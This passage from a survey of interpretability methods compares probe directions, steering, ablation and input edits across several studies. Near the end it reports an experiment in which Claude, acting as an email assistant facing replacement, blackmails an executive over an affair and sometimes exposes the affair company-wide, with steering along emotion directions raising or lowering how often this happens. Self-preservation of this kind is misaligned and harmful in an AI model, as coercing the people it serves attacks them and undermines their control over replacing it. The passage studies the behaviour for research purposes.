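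The steering was repeated with 35 directions. The correlation between a direction's decoded value and preference predicted its steering effect well, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two measures. If many of these directions had been copies that the model doesn't use, steering along them would have had no effect, however closely they followed preference. This is encouraging for someone who can read activations but not edit them, because they can measure a direction's correlation with preference without steering.

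But the 64 activities are different texts, not minimal pairs. "Defrauding the elderly" and "being trusted" differ in harmfulness, subject and nearly all their words, and any of these differences could affect both the decoded value and the choice. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary variation between texts predicted the steering effects. Minimal pairs might predict the effects better because they remove some correlates, but the experiment didn't test this.

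The 35 directions also provide less evidence than their number suggests. The main axis of variation among the 171 directions runs from fear to joy and accounts for 26% of their variance. If the model's choices depend only on how pleasant an activity seems, every pleasant emotion's direction will correlate with preference and raise it when added, and every unpleasant one will do the opposite. The correlation of 0.85 could then come largely from a single direction that the model uses and that is mixed into all 35. Sofroniew and colleagues also chose the 35 to include both strongly positive and strongly negative correlations with preference, which tends to raise the overall correlation. The result would be more convincing if the relationship also held among the pleasant emotions alone.

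### A probe that decodes well but cannot steer

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied probes that predict a number instead of a category. They fitted unregularised and regularised probes to the same activations. Unregularised probes use the weights that minimise squared prediction error. Regularised probes add a penalty for large weights, which keeps the weights small but makes the error somewhat larger. The researchers then intervened along each probe's directions.

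Emneby and colleagues' smaller network, a four-layer transformer, predicts the next symbol in a sequence. A hidden process moves between three states and produces one of three symbols at each step, so the best predictor must track the probability of each state. The probes decode these probabilities. The researchers used all 9,840 possible sequences of up to eight symbols, so good decoding can't be due to a lucky sample. For the intervention, they pushed the activations towards a chosen set of probabilities and compared the network's next prediction with the correct one for that set.

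The larger network was Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023. The probes decoded the birth years of 8,000 people from the activations at the end of each name, and the model completed "was born in 19" with a digit for the decade. The intervention replaced one person's value along the probe direction with another's, say the value for someone born in the 1920s with the value for someone born in the 1980s. If the model uses the direction, its predicted decade should move towards the 1980s.

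As a reference point, Emneby and colleagues also trained a direction directly on the outcomes of interventions. In the next table, lower errors are better, but the two networks' errors are on different scales.

| Network | Direction | Decoding error | Intervention error | Variance along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Unregularised probe | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 |
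| Small transformer | Regularised probe | 0.0040 | 0.002 | 5.1 |
| Small transformer | Trained on interventions | 0.0032 | 0.002 | 9.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Unregularised probe | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | Regularised probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | Trained on interventions | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

In both networks, the probe that decoded best was useless for intervening. In Llama-2-7B, intervening with it gave an error of 13.7, the same as not intervening. The regularised probe decoded less accurately but steered almost as well as the direction trained for steering.

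The last column points to the reason. We can describe any set of activations by its principal components, which are directions along which the activations vary independently of one another, in the sense of being uncorrelated. For each component, the probe's weight is:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + penalty)

Without a penalty, the denominator is tiny for a component that barely varies, so even a slight covariance with the target gives that component a very large weight. Suppose the target has a variance of 1 and the network uses component A but not component B.

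| Component | Variance | Covariance with the target | Weight without a penalty | Weight with a penalty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, used by the network | 4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| B, not used | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 |

The unregularised direction points almost entirely along B, and a push of length 1 along it moves A by only 0.04. Adding the penalty makes the direction point almost entirely along A.

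The unregularised probe's decoded value is 0.4 × A + 10 × B. Because B hardly varies, the B term has a standard deviation of only 0.1, compared with 0.8 for the A term. The decoded value therefore mostly follows A, the quantity the network uses. An input edit that changes A will change both the decoded value and the behaviour, even though a push along the probe's direction would barely change the behaviour.

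Emneby and colleagues' data on the small transformer in effect contain the complete input-edit test, because replacing, adding or deleting symbols turns one of the 9,840 sequences into another, as long as the result has between one and eight symbols. After any such edit, the unregularised probe's decoded value follows the correct probabilities almost exactly, and the network's predictions should follow them too, as far as it has learned the task. An input-edit test would therefore rate the unregularised probe at least as highly as the regularised one. We could correctly conclude that the decoded value tracks something the network uses, but we would be wrong to take the result as evidence that later layers read the activations along the probe's direction.

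In Llama-2-7B, much of the irrelevant covariance is sampling noise. Of the 4,096 components, 3,976 had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero. A component unrelated to the target typically gets an unregularised weight of size σ_f / (σ_v × √n), where σ_f is the standard deviation of the target, σ_v that of the component, and n the number of examples. With 8,000 people and a target standard deviation of 1, a component with a standard deviation of 1 gets a weight of about 0.01, and one with a standard deviation of 0.01 gets a weight of about 1.1.

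New data can expose this kind of noise. When Emneby and colleagues held back a fifth of the people, the unregularised probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the regularised probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. A researcher with read-only access can run this check. But it would not have helped with the small transformer, where the unregularised probe was about ten times more accurate than the regularised one even on held-back sequences, yet had no effect when used to intervene.

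She also can't choose the penalty as Emneby and colleagues did, by trying a range of values and keeping the one whose interventions worked best. One alternative is the mean difference. As the penalty grows without limit, each weight becomes proportional to its feature's covariance with the target, and for a label with two values, such as angry and calm, this gives the mean difference. The mean difference avoids the inflated weights, which may partly explain why it steered better than the best probe direction in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. It may not be the best choice, though, because in both networks the intervention error rose again once the penalty became too strong.

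The results for Llama-2-7B come from one model and one concept, and even the best direction only about halved the error. The theory is about probes that predict a continuous quantity, but most probes for concepts like anger use logistic regression. A logistic probe without a penalty could plausibly have the same weakness, but Emneby and colleagues leave this open.

### Features that feed the probe and features that feed the output

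Regularisation doesn't help if the network computes the decoded value and the behaviour from different internal quantities. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, looked for such a separation in two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They approximated part of each layer's calculation with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, so they could trace which features contributed to any chosen number.

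For each prompt, they traced the features behind a probe's decoded value and the features behind the model's most likely next word. They grouped the features by whether they appeared in only one trace or in both, then removed one group at a time. Each cell of the table gives the change in the decoded value, followed by the share of prompts whose most likely next word changed.

| Model and concept | Original decoded value | Without probe-only features | Without output-only features | Without shared features |
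|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxicity | 102.5 | −61.2; 0% | −0.7; 100% | −66.0; 38% |
| Gemma, truthfulness | 41.9 | −12.0; 25% | −0.03; 100% | −38.9; 67% |
| Llama, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.53; 0% | about 0; 100% | +0.24; 78% |
| Llama, truthfulness | 0.11 | about 0; 0% | −0.02; 100% | −0.03; 17% |

For toxicity in Gemma, removing the probe-only features eliminated 60% of the decoded value but never changed the next word. That part of the value works like a copy that the model doesn't use to choose the next word.

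Palit and colleagues conclude that representing a concept and producing the output rely on separable mechanisms. Their results support this for toxicity but much less for truthfulness. In Gemma, most of the truthfulness value depended on shared features, and removing those features also changed two-thirds of the next words. In Llama, removing the probe-only features did not change the truthfulness value.

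The measure of behaviour is also very coarse. Replacing "removed" with "deleted" would count as a change, even though the swap has nothing to do with toxicity. The output-only features are by definition ones that supported the original word, so it isn't surprising that removing them changed it. Checking only the next word also misses effects later in a reply, such as an added warning. For refunds, the researcher would need to remove the same features and count offers in complete replies.

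### Completeness and selectivity

An intervention that lacks the expected effect counts against a direction only if it changed the activations as intended. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, propose two criteria for checking this. Completeness is how fully an intervention changes the encoding of the target concept, and selectivity is how little it changes the encoding of other properties. They measure both with validation probes, trained on data not used to build the intervention. They balance these data so that the target concept is unrelated to the other properties.

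Suppose an intervention is meant to turn a calm message's activation into an angry one. If the validation probe then gives anger a probability of 0.9, the completeness is 0.9. If another validation probe gave swearing a probability of 0.3 before the intervention and 0.5 after it, the probability changed by 0.2. The largest possible change from 0.3 is 0.7, so the selectivity is 1 − 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.71. Canby and colleagues combine the two scores into one measure of reliability, their harmonic mean, which is 0.80 here. Reliability is low if either score is low, so an intervention that does nothing has low reliability even though it is perfectly selective.

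When the intervention is meant to remove a concept, completeness has a different target. The validation probe should assign a probability of 0.5 to both angry and calm. If it still assigns 0.8 to angry, it is 0.3 away from the target. The largest possible distance is 0.5, so the completeness is 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4.

Canby and colleagues tested several interventions on BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", the correct verb depends on whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural. The interventions targeted the subject's grammatical number, and selectivity measured whether the number of the nearby noun, "keys", stayed the same. The table shows four of the six methods at the last layer, each at its most reliable setting.

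| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves the activation to the opposite side of several linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Adjusts the activation to change a non-linear probe's prediction | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes the directions of several linear probes | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes a small set of directions chosen to defeat a linear probe | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

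AlterRep and INLP use the same probes, so the gap between them must come from what they do to the activation. Canby and colleagues suggest that removing a concept, as INLP does, is an impossible goal. Replacing "boy" with "boys" changes the subject from singular to plural, but no English sentence has a subject with no number. The validation probes were trained only on activations from real sentences, so their predictions for an activation that doesn't encode number may mean very little.

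Input edits don't have this problem, because the network computes every activation from a real text. They can still be incomplete or unselective, and the audit of the message pairs checks for roughly these two problems. Readers confirm completeness when they agree that the edited customer is angry, and stable ratings of politeness and seriousness indicate selectivity. A researcher with read-only access can also use separate messages to fit validation probes for rudeness and the seriousness of the fault, then check whether her angry edits change those decoded values too.

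The more reliable interventions in BERT generally had larger effects on behaviour. AlterRep reduced the share of correct verbs from 98.6% to almost zero at most settings, while the removal methods had weaker and less consistent effects. But the reliability ranking depends on the layer, and in the first nine of BERT's 12 layers, FGSM and two similar methods were more reliable than AlterRep. Like any probe, a validation probe can't show that later layers use the information it decodes.

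### Removing a direction without removing the concept

The single-direction ablation described at the start looks even weaker as a test of necessity. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that it can't show whether a network needs a concept, because the concept is usually still there afterwards. Suppose an activation has two entries that both equal y, the value of the concept, and the probe uses only the first. Ablation sets the first entry to zero, so the old probe fails, but a new probe can read y from the second entry just as well. The behaviour collapses if later layers read only the first entry and doesn't change if they read only the second, even though y is still available in both cases.

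Jiang removed one probe direction from the activations of each of 60 small networks of five types, then fitted a new probe to the altered activations. The networks had learned to track whether the number of ones in a sequence was odd or even, to combine a series of permutations, or to follow the depth of nested brackets. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

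To remove more directions, Jiang used INLP until no linear probe could beat chance or 100 directions were gone. Removing 100 of 128 directions does damage regardless of what they encode, so Jiang compared each result with the removal of equally many random directions. On the odd-or-even and permutation tasks, removing one direction had lowered the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the larger set eliminated 78–98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and network type, while removing random directions eliminated less than 4%. A researcher who had stopped after one direction would have wrongly concluded that the networks didn't use the information.

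The same problem could affect the bracket-sequence study by Sharma and colleagues, in which ablating the depth direction left accuracy unchanged. Fitting a new probe after the ablation would show whether depth could still be decoded from the activations.

Jiang rejects the usual conclusions from both large and small drops. This seems right for conclusions about the concept. But the researcher's question about refunds concerns a direction, and a large drop after removing that direction is good evidence that later layers depend on it, provided that removing random directions with similar variance causes no drop. Finding the concept elsewhere in the activations doesn't weaken that evidence.

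A drop of zero is weak evidence on both questions. Suppose again that both entries equal y, but y is now either 1 or −1, and the network answers according to the sign of their sum. Setting the first entry to zero changes the sum from 2y to y, so the answer stays the same even though the network uses both entries equally. Steering does show that the network uses the first entry. When y is 1, adding −3 to that entry changes the sum from 2 to −1 and reverses the answer.

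Removing many directions isn't conclusive either. In one of Jiang's networks on the odd-or-even task, a new linear probe scored 51.4% after 23 directions were removed, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the network solved the task as well as before. It may have stored the information in a form that linear probes can't read. In the pretrained language models, which have 768 entries per activation, the procedure reached chance in only 4 of 16 cases, even with 256 directions removed. The incomplete removal still made the two models lose 71% and 89% of their accuracy on the odd-or-even task, compared with 1–2% for random directions.

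### Where each method goes wrong

The two methods tend to fail in different situations. The table shows both methods applied to the anger direction, in the case where the angry rewrites change refunds.

| What is really happening | Editing the message | Intervening along the direction |
|---|---|---|
| The direction encodes anger, but the model doesn't use it | Joint shift, which wrongly suggests that the model uses it | No effect, correctly |
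| The direction encodes swearing, and the model uses it | Joint shift if the edit adds swearing, but a crossed design can reveal the mistake | Refunds change, but the result doesn't show what the direction encodes |
| The decoded value follows a quantity the model uses, but the direction mostly points along components that barely vary | Joint shift, which is correct about the value but not about the direction | No effect, although the model uses the quantity |
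| The model uses the direction and also a second copy | Joint shift, correctly | Ablation may have no effect, but a strong enough push does |
| The intervention produces activations that no message would | Can't happen | Behaviour may change for unrelated reasons |

Input edits are therefore better for finding out what a direction tracks, while interventions are better for finding out whether anything depends on it. Input edits can wrongly suggest that a network uses a direction, typically because the edit shifts both the activation along that direction and the output. With interventions, the typical error is to conclude that the network doesn't use a direction because ablating it had no effect.

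Steering can make a concept's effect look larger or smaller than it is, depending on the strength used. In another of Sofroniew and colleagues' experiments, Claude played an email assistant who learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" direction at 5% of the length of a typical activation raised this to 72%, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to zero. With the "angry" direction, blackmail was most common at about 2.5% and became rarer at higher strengths. At 10%, the model sometimes revealed the affair to the whole company, which gave up its leverage. A researcher who tried only the strongest steering could easily have underestimated the effect of anger.

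The preference experiment used a much stronger push, half the length of a typical activation. Probably few real messages move the activations that far along one emotion, so the 212 and 303 Elo points may not describe the effect of ordinary changes in the decoded value. Jiang also cites Makelov and colleagues (2024), who found that an intervention can change the output through a normally dormant pathway. Emneby and colleagues reduced this risk in Llama-2-7B by copying values from activations for real people instead of inventing them.

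A researcher with read-only access can at least check for the low-variance problem, because she can calculate the variance along her direction from recorded activations. Jiang compares it with the variance along random directions and doesn't interpret a single-direction ablation if the ratio is below three. This threshold doesn't transfer to every model. In Llama-2-7B, one component of the activations has a variance of 25,570, which is enough by itself to give random directions an average variance of about 6.2 across the 4,096 dimensions. The regularised direction (variance 3.8) and the one trained on interventions (8.3) would both fail, although they were the two that worked. She should exclude any component with such extreme variance before making the comparison.
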